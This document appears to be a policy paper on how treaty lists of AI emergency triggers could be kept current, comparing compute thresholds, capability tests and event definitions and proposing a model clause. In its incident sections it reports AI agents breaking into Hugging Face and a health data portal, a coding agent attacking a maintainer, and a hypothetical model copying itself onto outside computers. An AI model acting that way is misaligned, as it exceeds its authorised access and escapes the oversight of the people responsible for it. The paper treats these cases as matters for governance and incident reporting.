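| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ | European Commission, by delegated act | None in Article 51 |
| California SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ | State legislature | Yearly, first report due 1 January 2027 |
| New York RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ | Normally the state legislature | Yearly report from 1 January 2028 |

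### More models above the threshold

In April 2025, about 30 publicly available models exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP and two exceeded 10²⁶. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how these totals will grow. The table gives its median forecast for the end of each year, with the 90 per cent range in brackets.

| End of year | Above 10²⁵ | Above 10²⁶ | Above 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|
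| 2024 | 23 (18–27) | 0 | 0 |
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 0 |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 2 (0–5) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 10 (1–20) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 27 (9–56) |

The forecast starts with the total computation used for AI, which Kumar and Manning expect to grow about 4.1-fold a year. This rate is a weighted average of a detailed projection of 3.4-fold growth and the 6.3-fold growth seen in past training runs, with the projection given three times as much weight. They then assumed that developers would spend 40 per cent of the total on training released models, falling to 30 per cent from 2027, and divided that share among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, about 90 per cent of training compute went into models within a factor of ten of the largest.

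The table also shows how quickly legislators would have to raise a threshold to keep the number of covered models steady. The median is 23 models above 10²⁵ at the end of 2024, 24 above 10²⁶ at the end of 2026 and 27 above 10²⁷ at the end of 2028. The threshold would therefore have to rise about tenfold every two years:

doubling time = 2 ÷ log₂(10) ≈ 0.6 years, or about seven months

The Wassenaar limit on computer speed doubled about every 2.4 years, so this threshold would have to rise four times as fast.

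The forecast's ranges contain all the actual counts from 2020 to 2023, but this is a weak test because Kumar and Manning fitted their model to data that included those years. Their data cover only notable models, so the median counts are probably too low. But the counts may also include models that a given law doesn't cover, such as those released only in China. The forecast also omits models that developers use internally and never release, which is a more serious problem for an emergency list.

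Kumar and Manning also examined a threshold tied to the largest training run to date. A regulator might, for instance, reset it every three months to a tenth of the largest run at the start of the period. Their median forecast is that 14 to 16 new models a year would exceed such a threshold from 2025 to 2028, with a range of 6 to 35. This would keep the regulator's workload fairly steady if developers disclosed their largest runs. But a model would drop out of the rules because someone had trained a much larger one, even though it was as capable as before. A relative threshold is therefore a poor way to mark a fixed level of danger.

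### The same capability below the threshold

A compute threshold can also become too high, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. Suppose a threshold exactly matches some dangerous capability when negotiators choose it. If the compute needed for that capability then falls by a factor of g every year, after t years the threshold is too high by a factor of:

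gᵗ

The value of g is uncertain and probably differs between capabilities. The next table therefore applies two illustrative rates, a threefold and a sixfold fall each year, to delays from earlier sections.

| Delay | Example | Too high at 3-fold a year | Too high at 6-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 months | EU copying of recent Wassenaar changes | 2.7 times | 5.2 times |
| 15 months | US enactment of the 70 WT computer limit | 3.9 times | 9.4 times |
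| 27 months | Salisbury attack to the new chemical entries taking effect | 12 times | 56 times |
| 4 years | Longest gaps between changes to the computer limit | 81 times | 1,296 times |

For a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, after the 15-month delay a developer could reach the same capability with about 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations at the slower rate, or 1.1 × 10²⁵ at the faster one. After four years, a developer would need 1.2 × 10²⁴ or 8 × 10²². Training runs of that size are already common. In Kumar and Manning's data, developers had released 19 notable models above 10²⁴ by the end of 2023, and 54 above 10²³.

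These results assume steady progress, but a single discovery might bring several years' improvement at once, or progress might slow down. Some capabilities may also need a large model no matter how good the methods become. The four-year figures are the least reliable, because the effect of a small error in the yearly rate grows each year.

Even so, the calculation suggests that to keep the error below a factor of two, a new threshold would have to take effect every 7.6 months at the slower rate, or every 4.6 months at the faster one. By comparison, the Wassenaar Arrangement changed its computer limit once a year in its most active period.

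The growth of training runs makes the problem worse. Over the past decade, the training compute of frontier models has grown four- to fivefold a year, according to an estimate that Kumar and Manning cite. At that rate, the largest runs grow by a factor of 5.7 to 7.5 in 15 months. Suppose a threshold initially marks both the largest training run and the point where a dangerous capability appears. Fifteen months later, the two points are between 22 and 70 times apart:

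3.9 × 5.7 ≈ 22, and 9.4 × 7.5 ≈ 70

A single threshold can then no longer follow both the largest training runs and the dangerous capability. If members raise it to keep up with the largest runs, they exempt models that have the capability, but lowering it to catch those models also covers many more ordinary ones.

The training compute thresholds in California and New York include computation used for any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that a developer applies to an earlier model, so a developer can't avoid them by dividing training into stages. But they don't count the computation a finished model uses to answer questions. Many models do better on hard problems when they can use more computation on each answer, and developers can add software that lets a model use tools or check its own work. A model could therefore gain a dangerous capability after release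 without any change in its training compute.

### Incident definitions that depend on the number

An outdated compute threshold can also weaken a duty that seems unrelated to compute. New York's act requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 72 hours. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must also tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. These incidents include a loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury.

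This trigger depends on compute as well as on an event, because "frontier model" means one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. If a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations caused the same deaths, the developer would have no duty to report them under this provision. As training methods improve, more of the models capable of causing such an incident could fall below the threshold. Anyone who borrows the wording for an international list would also be adopting that threshold.

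The act's definition of catastrophic risk also includes measures of harm, which are death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion of damage to property. Inflation will slowly reduce the real value of the dollar figure, but better algorithms don't affect either number. However, a trigger based on such harm gives a warning only after the harm has happened. In New York's act, these figures too apply only to harm from frontier models.

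### The American threshold that could raise itself

In January 2025, the United States adopted a rule, since withdrawn, with a threshold that officials could update without amending the text. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) controlled the export of model weights, the numerical values a model learns in training. Entry 4E091 covered models trained with 10²⁶ or more operations, unless the developer had published the weights. Officials thought controlling smaller models would be ineffective, because these were already stored around the world and available from foreign suppliers. They also expected the next generation of models to make dangerous activities significantly easier.

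A note to the entry exempted any model trained with fewer operations than it would take to match the most capable published model. In effect, the control applied from:

threshold = the larger of 10²⁶ and N

Here N is the number of operations needed to train a model as capable as the best published one, using the most efficient published methods. Suppose N was 3 × 10²⁶. A closed model (one with unpublished weights) trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations would have been exempt, while one trained with 4 × 10²⁶ would have needed a licence. If somebody then published a stronger model that raised N to 5 × 10²⁶, the closed model trained with 4 × 10²⁶ operations would have become exempt too.

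This is a form of foreign availability. A buyer has little reason to steal or divert a closed model if a better one is free to download. In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security knew of no published model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so the exemption probably made no difference at first. It was meant to release closed models from control as published ones caught up.

The adjustment could raise N to correct over-coverage but could not lower it. To give exporters certainty, the note stated that N "should not decrease with algorithmic improvements". If a new training method had halved the compute needed to match the best published model, N would not have fallen. The formula also had a minimum of 10²⁶, so it could not have covered a dangerous model trained with less compute. Correcting under-coverage would have required a later amendment.

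The adjustment was also not fully automatic, because somebody still had to work out N. Exporters could classify a model themselves using guidance from the bureau, or technical opinions from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy, if any had been published. Otherwise, they could ask the bureau to classify it. A delay in publishing an opinion could have kept a model under control after an equally capable one had become public.

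The rule was more careful than the state laws about how to count operations. For a simple network, its technical notes count six operations for each weight and each item of training data, two to produce an output and four to correct the weights:

training operations = 6 × number of weights × number of data items

By this formula, a model with 500 billion weights trained on 33 trillion items of data needs about 10²⁶ operations. The notes also covered distillation, in which a model is trained on another model's output. If more than 10 per cent of the training operations used unpublished data from a single model, the exporter had to add the operations that had generated the data. If that model's weights were unpublished, the exporter also had to add the operations used to train it. This would have made it harder to stay below the threshold through distillation. New York's amended definition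 does not mention distillation.

The rule was drafted less carefully elsewhere. Developers could adapt a published model without a licence if they used only a limited amount of further training. The explanation at the front of the rule put the basic allowance at 2 × 10²⁵ operations, but the entry itself put it at 2.5 × 10²⁵. A company that used 2.2 × 10²⁵ might therefore have needed a licence according to the explanation, but not according to the entry. The entry would normally prevail, but a rule with a self-adjusting threshold can evidently still contradict itself when it gives the same number in two places.

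This design would not suit most emergency triggers. An equally capable public model reduces the value of guarding a closed one, but it does not make an accident with the closed one less harmful. Publishing a dangerous model might itself be a reason to warn other states.

### When the test itself expires

Training compute is only an indirect measure of what a model can do, so negotiators might prefer to set a threshold in terms of capability. The AI Act already lets officials classify models using benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. The American rule also relied on benchmarks to decide which published model was the most capable. A model crosses a capability threshold by performing the task, however little compute its developer used, but the test used to measure that capability can stop working.

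Suppose a list required states to report any model that scored above 90 per cent on a biology test with 50 questions. Once ordinary models passed 90 per cent, states would have to report almost every new release. They could raise the limit to 97 per cent, but then a single question would separate a model that scored 98 per cent and had to be reported from one that scored 96 per cent and did not. If the official answers to three questions were wrong, a model that answered everything correctly would score 94 per cent and would not be reported.

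A benchmark that had reached its ceiling would also have stopped the American threshold from adjusting. If two successive published models both got nearly full marks, officials could not have shown that the second was more capable. N would have stayed at the compute needed for the first, and closed models no better than the second would have remained subject to controls.

Another way to measure capability is by the length of task that a model can complete. Testers time skilled people on a range of tasks, then find the length at which the model succeeds half the time. This is called its time horizon. The scale has no maximum score, but the collection of tasks has a longest one, and beyond that the testers can give only a minimum. The time left before a model outgrows the test is roughly:

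months left = doubling time in months × log₂(longest task ÷ current time horizon)

Suppose the longest task in a test takes eight hours and the current horizon is one hour. Models will reach the test's limit in 18 months if the horizon doubles every six months, or in a year if it doubles every four. Now suppose a treaty required notification at 40 hours. At the slower rate, a model would reach that level after about 32 months, but from month 18 the testers could say only that its horizon was at least eight hours. Even after the model passed 40 hours, a government could truthfully report that no test had shown that the trigger had been met.

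The remedy is to add longer tasks, which is slow because people have to complete them first. Having three people attempt each of 100 new tasks, at about 40 hours per attempt, would take about 12,000 hours of skilled work, or six to seven years for one full-time worker. Testers would have to start well before the old tasks ran out.

Results also depend on test conditions, such as which tools the model can use and how much computation it gets. A list would have to fix these conditions, just as the Wassenaar list specifies the standard for measuring a machine tool's accuracy. But the conditions can also go out of date if developers find better ways to use the same model. Once members change the conditions or replace the tasks, an old limit of 40 hours may no longer describe the same ability. They would have to choose the number again, as Wassenaar members did when they replaced their measure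 of computer speed in 2005.

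## Writing revision rules for a list of AI emergency triggers

Anyone drafting a list of AI emergency triggers has to decide what to include, which parts should be easy to change, who may change the list and when, and what happens if an emergency matches no entry. States have answered similar questions for shipping, the ozone layer and public health, with rules very different from those of the export control regimes. None of those rules deals with AI, so any lessons for AI are inferences, except where a named source makes the argument.

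### The American–Chinese incident channel

The most likely early use for such a list is in a channel that the United States and China announced in late September 2026 for warning each other about AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the two governments also planned talks by November.

In the official texts quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House refers to "SI incidents" and the Chinese State Council to "AI incidents". "SI" stands for "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI, so both sides presumably mean the same thing. But "super intelligence" usually means AI far more capable than people, and on that reading the American text would leave out accidents with ordinary models.

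The channel was still unfinished in November. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, reports US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that the two countries are setting it up so that either can promptly warn the other of serious incidents. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) gives a similar account. On this description, each government will be able to send a warning but will not be obliged to.

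Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent then reported an understanding that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. However, no written statement from the talks includes it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. No agreed definition of a reportable incident was publicly known by early December. The two leaders expected to meet again that month at the G20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

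Outside experts have suggested what the channel might cover. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo proposes a trigger for any AI agent that gains unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on incidents that do serious physical or economic damage, such as an AI system accidentally launching a cyberattack that forces a hospital to close. His colleague Melanie Sisson separates accidents and unexpected behaviour during research from deliberate attacks. She thinks both leaders should hear quickly about any incident that affects nuclear command systems.

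Triolo also points out that each government would first need a domestic system requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents. Without those reports, a government might not learn of an incident in order to warn others.

Most voting rules are useless in a treaty with only two members, since neither can outvote the other. But the two governments could agree that a proposed trigger takes effect unless one of them objects, or that their technical staff may add a trigger for a trial period.

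### Choosing between events, capabilities and compute

Compute thresholds go out of date faster than capability tests or descriptions of events. A threshold meant to mark a dangerous capability could be too high by a factor of two within five to eight months. Capability tests probably last longer, but only until models become too capable for them. A description of an event can last for years, because a developer that has lost the ability to shut down a system running on outside computers has the same problem whatever the size of the model.

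However, existing event triggers often come too late because they require somebody to have been harmed. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) finds this fault in most of the reporting triggers in the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53. Under SB 53, the theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only once it has led to harm. The developer can detect the theft but may never learn what the thief did with the model.

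They propose that three kinds of event should go straight to international coordination, whether or not anyone has been hurt: AI assistance with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the theft or escape of model weights, and a developer's loss of control over a model. They think such early triggers make sense when there is little time to intervene, when severe and irreversible harm is likely, and when nobody can see both the danger and its results.

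Gomez and colleagues put other incidents through a series of questions about AI's causal role, the severity of the harm, its spread across borders and whether it can be reversed. They also group incidents with a common cause, so that many small harms can count as one large one. A near miss can lead to an alert, which is milder than escalation and involves states sharing information or offering help.

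They tried the scheme on ten incidents, of which five led to escalation, two led to alerts, and three were discarded. The escalated cases included a cyber-espionage campaign in which state-sponsored hackers used Anthropic's Claude Code. An exposed database holding 1.5 million access tokens for an AI agent platform led to an alert because it had caused little harm but could have caused a lot.

This is a small test, and the people who designed the scheme also judged the results. Some of their judgements are hard to follow. Two cases led to escalation because of their combined harm, which has to reach level 4 on a five-level scale, yet Gomez and colleagues also report that neither case reached level 4 in any single category of harm. Even a trigger without a number needs a careful definition. Loss of developer control is supposed to cause immediate escalation, but a case in which an AI coding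 agent publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its code led only to an alert. Nobody had identified the agent's operator or model, so perhaps nobody could tell whether its developer had lost control.

Some harms also have no clear beginning. Gomez and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimate that about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. A trigger based on such cases would be met every week. Gomez and colleagues recommend setting a baseline and reporting abnormal changes from it, as banks do with fraud losses. This approach seems better suited to routine reports than to an emergency list, at least until developers measure such harms in the same way.

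An event entry can include numbers, which go out of date slowly if they measure effects on people instead of the state of the technology. For example, the EU's rules for financial firms use thresholds such as 100,000 affected clients, 24 hours of disruption or two affected member states.

The choice between early and late triggers affects which incidents are covered. In July 2026, almost 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise. Triolo's trigger would clearly cover a similar break-in that crossed the border between the two countries, but Chan's might not, depending on how much damage the break-in did.

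Most entries should therefore describe events, including some that come before any harm. Capability entries are useful for dangers that a developer can find by testing before release. A government could use compute to help decide which companies must set up monitoring systems, but event entries should also cover models below any compute threshold, unlike New York's, which apply only to models above one.

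### What goes in the treaty and what in the annex

The Safety of Life at Sea convention (SOLAS), a treaty on ship safety, can be amended in two ways. acts.co.za's *Merchant Shipping Act, 1951* (1951) reproduces the convention's text because South Africa attached it to that law. A change to the articles or to the first chapter of the annex needs the express acceptance of two-thirds of the member governments, and binds only those that accept it. The rest of the annex, which contains the technical rules, is easier to amend.

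The Montreal Protocol restricts chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Under UNEP's *Article 2*, members can "adjust" the limits on a substance that the protocol already covers, and the adjustment binds all of them. To add a new substance, they need a separate amendment, which requires ratification. This suits a treaty that mainly phases out known chemicals in stages. It would suit an AI list badly, because members could change numbers quickly but could add new dangers only after ratification.

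An AI treaty should put the named events and any thresholds in an annex that members can change easily. The main text should contain the duty to notify, the deadlines, the rule for unlisted events and the revision procedure. Test conditions, such as which tools a model may use, could go in a technical manual that experts update without a vote.

A state may fear that others will use the easy revision procedure to expand its obligations. The main text can limit this by fixing what an annex entry may require. If an entry can only require a state to send a notice with certain information, nobody can later use the annex to demand inspections or a halt to training.

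The main text should also protect those who report. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI does not treat reporting a serious incident as an admission of wrongdoing. Triolo adds that how long the American–Chinese channel lasts would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

### Who decides on a change

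The table gives the rules for changing the technical parts of SOLAS, adjusting the Montreal Protocol and amending the International Health Regulations, the World Health Organization's (WHO) binding rules on the international spread of disease.

| Rules | Vote | Time limits | Who is bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOLAS technical annex | Two-thirds of the governments present and voting, with at least a third of all members present | Six months' circulation; normally two years for objections, at least one; six more months before it takes effect | All except objectors |
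| Montreal Protocol adjustments | Consensus if possible; otherwise two-thirds, including a majority of the developing countries with special terms and a majority of the others | Six months' notice; normally takes effect six months after notification | All members |
| International Health Regulations | Majority in the World Health Assembly | 18 months to reject and 24 months to take effect, for the 2022 amendments | All except states that reject |

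The maritime rules replaced a procedure that had failed. Between 1966 and 1973, members of the 1960 SOLAS convention adopted six sets of amendments. Two-thirds of the members had to accept each set before it could take effect, and none received enough acceptances, according to *Conventions*, a guide by the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency. In 1974, members put all six sets into a new convention, along with a "tacit acceptance" procedure.

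Under tacit acceptance, a government that does nothing counts as accepting an amendment. Suppose a treaty has 150 members. Under the old rule, an amendment did not take effect until 100 governments had formally accepted it. Under the new one, it takes effect unless more than 50 object in time or the objectors' merchant fleets make up at least half of the world's tonnage. The IMO says amendments now generally take effect within 18 to 24 months.

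Even so, the maritime timetable would be much too slow for AI. Six months of circulation, a year for objections and a further six months add up to two years, not counting the time to write the proposal. But it is worth copying the rule that silence counts as acceptance and a small minority can't block a change.

SOLAS also penalises opting out. If a government objects to an amendment, other governments need not recognise its ships' safety certificates on the matters the amendment covers. Under an AI treaty, a state that opts out of an entry could similarly lose the right to receive notices under it. That would be a weaker penalty, because other states would probably want to warn it anyway if the danger could spread. But without some penalty, the states most likely to have an emergency could opt out without losing anything.

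Giving the most important states extra voting power can bring back the veto. The Montreal Protocol once required that the two-thirds majority also represent at least half of all consumption of the controlled substances, according to an older text published by UNEP. Members later replaced the consumption requirement with separate majorities of developing and other countries. Suppose an AI treaty required one majority among states that host leading AI developers and another among the rest. If only the United States and China counted as hosts, a majority would require both, so either could block any change. Both might refuse to join on other terms, so drafters would have to weigh their membership against a faster procedure.

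A technical body could act faster than any vote, but governments dislike delegating such powers. According to VOA, Trump has said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Other governments might object that the experts aren't accountable to anyone, or that a few rich states would choose them, which is similar to what critics of the Australia Group say about its lists.

A narrow power for the experts to list events might be acceptable if each entry lasted at most one year and created only a duty to send notices, and if members could vote to remove it at any time. For ordinary changes, a silence procedure with a two-thirds vote after an objection seems the best compromise, because changes pass quickly when no state objects and a single objection can't block them.

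### Reviews, expiry dates and urgent changes

Frequent changes to a list are hard on the people who have to follow it. SOLAS members once agreed that amendments should take effect only every four years, later abandoned the practice, and restored it in 2014. Under IMO's *Guidance on Entry into Force of Amendments to the 1974 SOLAS Convention* (2014), an amendment adopted less than 18 months before the end of a cycle waits for the end of the next one, because the convention requires at least 18 months between adoption and effect. An amendment adopted just after 1 July 2018 would therefore have taken effect on 1 January 2024, five and a half years later.

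The committee has not always kept to these dates. A resolution published by the UK government (2026) set 1 January 2024 as the date when certain amendments would count as accepted. They would take effect six months later, in July, in the middle of a cycle.

Shipowners need predictable rules because they order ships long before they use them and run them for decades. A notification list requires much less investment. A company has to update its monitoring and train its staff, and a government has to brief its duty officers. Changing the list only on two fixed dates a year, except in emergencies, would probably be predictable enough.

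The IMO guidance also allows exceptions to the cycle. One applies after a serious accident, or a near miss that could have caused one, if similar incidents are likely to affect a significant part of the world's fleet and the existing rules are inadequate. An AI treaty should copy the reference to near misses, so that members can add an entry before anyone is hurt. But the exception only avoids the wait for the next cycle. The convention's 18-month minimum still applies, so an urgent route for AI would need much shorter deadlines.

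An expiry date forces members to reconsider an entry, and one might have prompted a review of Wassenaar's controls on metal processing. Under consensus, however, it also lets any one state end an entry by refusing to renew it. Members should therefore use expiry dates only if a majority can renew an entry. Expiry dates matter more for numerical thresholds than for descriptions of events. If a threshold lapses, states can still use the general rule for unlisted cases to judge the events it covered.

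Automatic indexing avoids a vote but can follow the wrong measure, as a compute threshold tied to the largest training run would. Indexing works better when somebody already publishes figures for exactly what members care about. For instance, a $1 billion damage limit could safely rise with consumer prices.

Administrative delays can hold up a change even when the voting rule is fast. Members of the Montreal Protocol agreed adjustments in Copenhagen in November 1992, and the UN's *Montreal Protocol Handbook* gives their effective date as 22 September, which must mean 1993. Adjustments normally take effect six months after formal notification, so almost four months seem to have passed before members received it. A drafter should also set a deadline for sending the notification.

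### Covering events that nobody listed

The health regulations change slowly. The 2022 amendments took effect two years later, on 31 May 2024 (WHO notice, reproduced in Government of Canada, 2024). The 2024 amendments allowed the same two years for states still under the older rules (WHO, 2024). The regulations can still deal with a previously unknown disease because they do not rely on the list alone.

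Annex 2, WHO's *Decision Instrument for the Assessment and Notification of Events*, names four diseases that a state must always report: smallpox, polio caused by the wild virus, human influenza of a new subtype, and severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS). For any other event of possible international concern, including one with an unknown cause, officials answer four general questions:

1. Is the effect on public health serious?
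2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk of international spread?
4. Is there a significant risk of restrictions on international travel or trade?

The state must notify WHO if the answer to any two of the questions is yes. States have 48 hours to assess reports of urgent events, according to a presentation by the Pan American Health Organization (PAHO, 2023). They then have another 24 hours to notify WHO under the amended regulations published by the Council of the EU. If an event doesn't qualify, officials reassess it when they learn more.

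A WHO briefing describes two arrangements for less clear cases. For certain diseases with a record of rapid international spread, officials must always work through the questions, but they report only if the answers require it. A state can also consult WHO about an event that it doesn't have to report or still knows too little about.

An AI version could keep the structure and change the questions. Officials might ask whether the event could cause serious harm, whether it surprised the developer, whether it could affect computers or people in other states, and whether another state might mistake it for an attack. The last question replaces the one about travel and trade. It fits Bessent's stated aim of preventing misunderstandings, one of several he gave for the American–Chinese dialogue.

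VOA reports that Australia said in 2026 that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. This case can serve as a test. If the breach surprised OpenAI, the answers to the second and third questions would be yes, and the United States would have had to notify Australia, even if the breach had done no serious harm and was not covered by a compute threshold or a list of harms.

General questions depend on judgement, so two governments may answer them differently for the same event. Negotiators can find out how often this happens before they adopt the text. In 2009, Haustein, Hollmeyer and colleagues invited the official contact points of 193 countries to apply Annex 2 to ten fictitious health events, and compared their answers with one another and with those of an expert panel. A similar test with ten fictitious AI events would show which questions need clearer wording. Some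 governments may be able to add it to an existing multinational exercise. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), an index that rates countries, looks for such exercises with AI scenarios.

The health deadlines may be too long for AI. Under New York's law, a developer normally has 72 hours to report an incident to the state. If the government then took 48 hours to assess the report and 24 to send a notice, other governments might hear of an emergency six days after the developer did. The EU's code of practice is stricter for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, which developers must report within two days, but it allows five days for serious cybersecurity breaches. A treaty could shorten the delay by requiring governments to send an unconfirmed notice as soon as they have good reason to suspect an emergency.

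### When a false alarm is worth the cost

A wrongly controlled export costs a company time or a sale. A mistaken notice may cost only a few hours of officials' attention, which is a reason to make AI triggers broader than export controls. If p is the probability that an emergency is real, B the benefit of warning others about a real one and C the cost of a false alarm, a state should notify when:

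p × B > (1 − p) × C

This is the same as p > C ÷ (B + C). If a timely warning does 99 times as much good as a false alarm does harm, a state should send a notice whenever the chance of a real emergency is above 1 per cent.

But if states sent 100 notices a year at that probability, about 99 would be false, and recipients might stop reading them carefully. Between rivals, a single false alarm could also do harm if the recipient prepared for an attack or used the notice to learn about the sender's systems. A notice may also reveal a weakness that a third party could exploit.

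States could reduce these problems by sending two kinds of notice, much like the alerts and escalations of Gomez and colleagues. In an alert, a state would ask the recipient's technical staff to watch for something. It would send an emergency notice to senior officials at once. States could then use broad questions for alerts and keep a short list of events for emergencies.

### One new danger under four procedures

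Suppose a laboratory shows on 1 January (month 0) that an AI model can copy itself onto outside computers and keep running there, and no entry on the list covers this. A government takes two months to write a proposal and submits it on 1 March.

In a yearly consensus cycle, proposals close in April and members decide at the start of December, in month 11. This timeline assumes the new entry takes effect immediately.

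The chemical treaty's procedure takes 373 days from submission if nobody objects and officials use the usual time at each step. The entry takes effect the following March, in month 14.

With a 90-day silence procedure, the entry takes effect at the end of May, in month 5.

Under provisional listing, a technical body can add an entry without a government's proposal. If the body needs one month to check the evidence, the entry takes effect in month 1 and expires after a year unless members confirm it.

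The next table assumes that one state objects, that all the other members support the entry, and that the chemical treaty's conference meets in late November.

| Procedure | Month of effect, no objection | Month of effect, one objection |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly consensus cycle | 11 | 23 at the earliest, and never if the state keeps objecting |
| Chemical treaty's procedure | 14 | 17 |
| 90-day silence, then consensus at the December meeting | 5 | 11 at the earliest, and never if the state keeps objecting |
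| 90-day silence, then a two-thirds vote within 30 days | 5 | 6 |
| Provisional listing, confirmed by consensus | 1 | 1, but the entry lapses in month 13 |
| Provisional listing, confirmed by two-thirds | 1 | 1, and the entry stays |

If no one objects, the consensus cycle is faster than the chemical treaty's procedure, but this is partly luck. If the laboratory had made its discovery on 1 March, the proposal would have missed the April deadline and waited until December of the next year, 21 months after the discovery. The chemical treaty's procedure would still have taken 14 months, because a state can start it on any day.

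An objection matters most where members decide by consensus. A silence procedure saves six months when no one objects, but a determined objector can still block the change. A provisional listing takes effect on time whether or not anyone objects, but if members must confirm it unanimously, an objector can still end it a year later.

The delay can also make any compute figure in the entry out of date. Suppose members set the figure in month 0 and apply it in month 14. If the compute needed for the capability falls by a factor of three to six each year, the figure will be 3.6 to 8.1 times too high by the time they apply it.

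These times apply to the duty between states. If each government then had to copy the entry into its own law, as the EU does with export controls, companies might not have to report the event for another 11 months. National laws should therefore refer to whatever version of the treaty's annex is in force, where constitutions allow this. Otherwise a government could have to report events that no company has to tell it about.

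All these procedures leave a gap between the discovery and the new entry, even if it is only a month. A general duty would apply during that time, provided the government concerned judged the event honestly.

### A model clause

The following text is an illustration that no state or organisation has proposed. It combines the scenario's silence procedure, two-thirds vote and provisional listing with a general duty modelled on the health regulations.

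1. A party shall notify the other parties of any event involving an AI system in its territory, or a developer based there, if the event (a) appears in the Annex or (b) meets at least two of the general criteria in this treaty. It shall assess an event within 48 hours of learning of it and send any notice within 24 hours of the assessment. It may mark a notice as unconfirmed and later withdraw it.
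2. Any party may propose a change to the Annex. The change takes effect 90 days after the secretariat circulates it, unless a party objects. If a party objects, the parties shall vote within 30 days of that deadline, and a two-thirds majority of those present and voting may adopt the change with immediate effect.
3. A party that votes against a new entry may exempt itself by giving written reasons. While exempt, it has no right to receive notices under that entry. No exemption affects paragraph 1(b).
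4. The technical panel may add an event to the Annex provisionally. The entry takes effect on publication and lapses after 12 months unless the parties confirm it under paragraph 2. A two-thirds majority may end it sooner.
5. A numerical threshold lapses 12 months after it takes effect unless a two-thirds majority renews it.
6. A notice is not an admission of fault, and recipients may use it only to prevent or limit harm.
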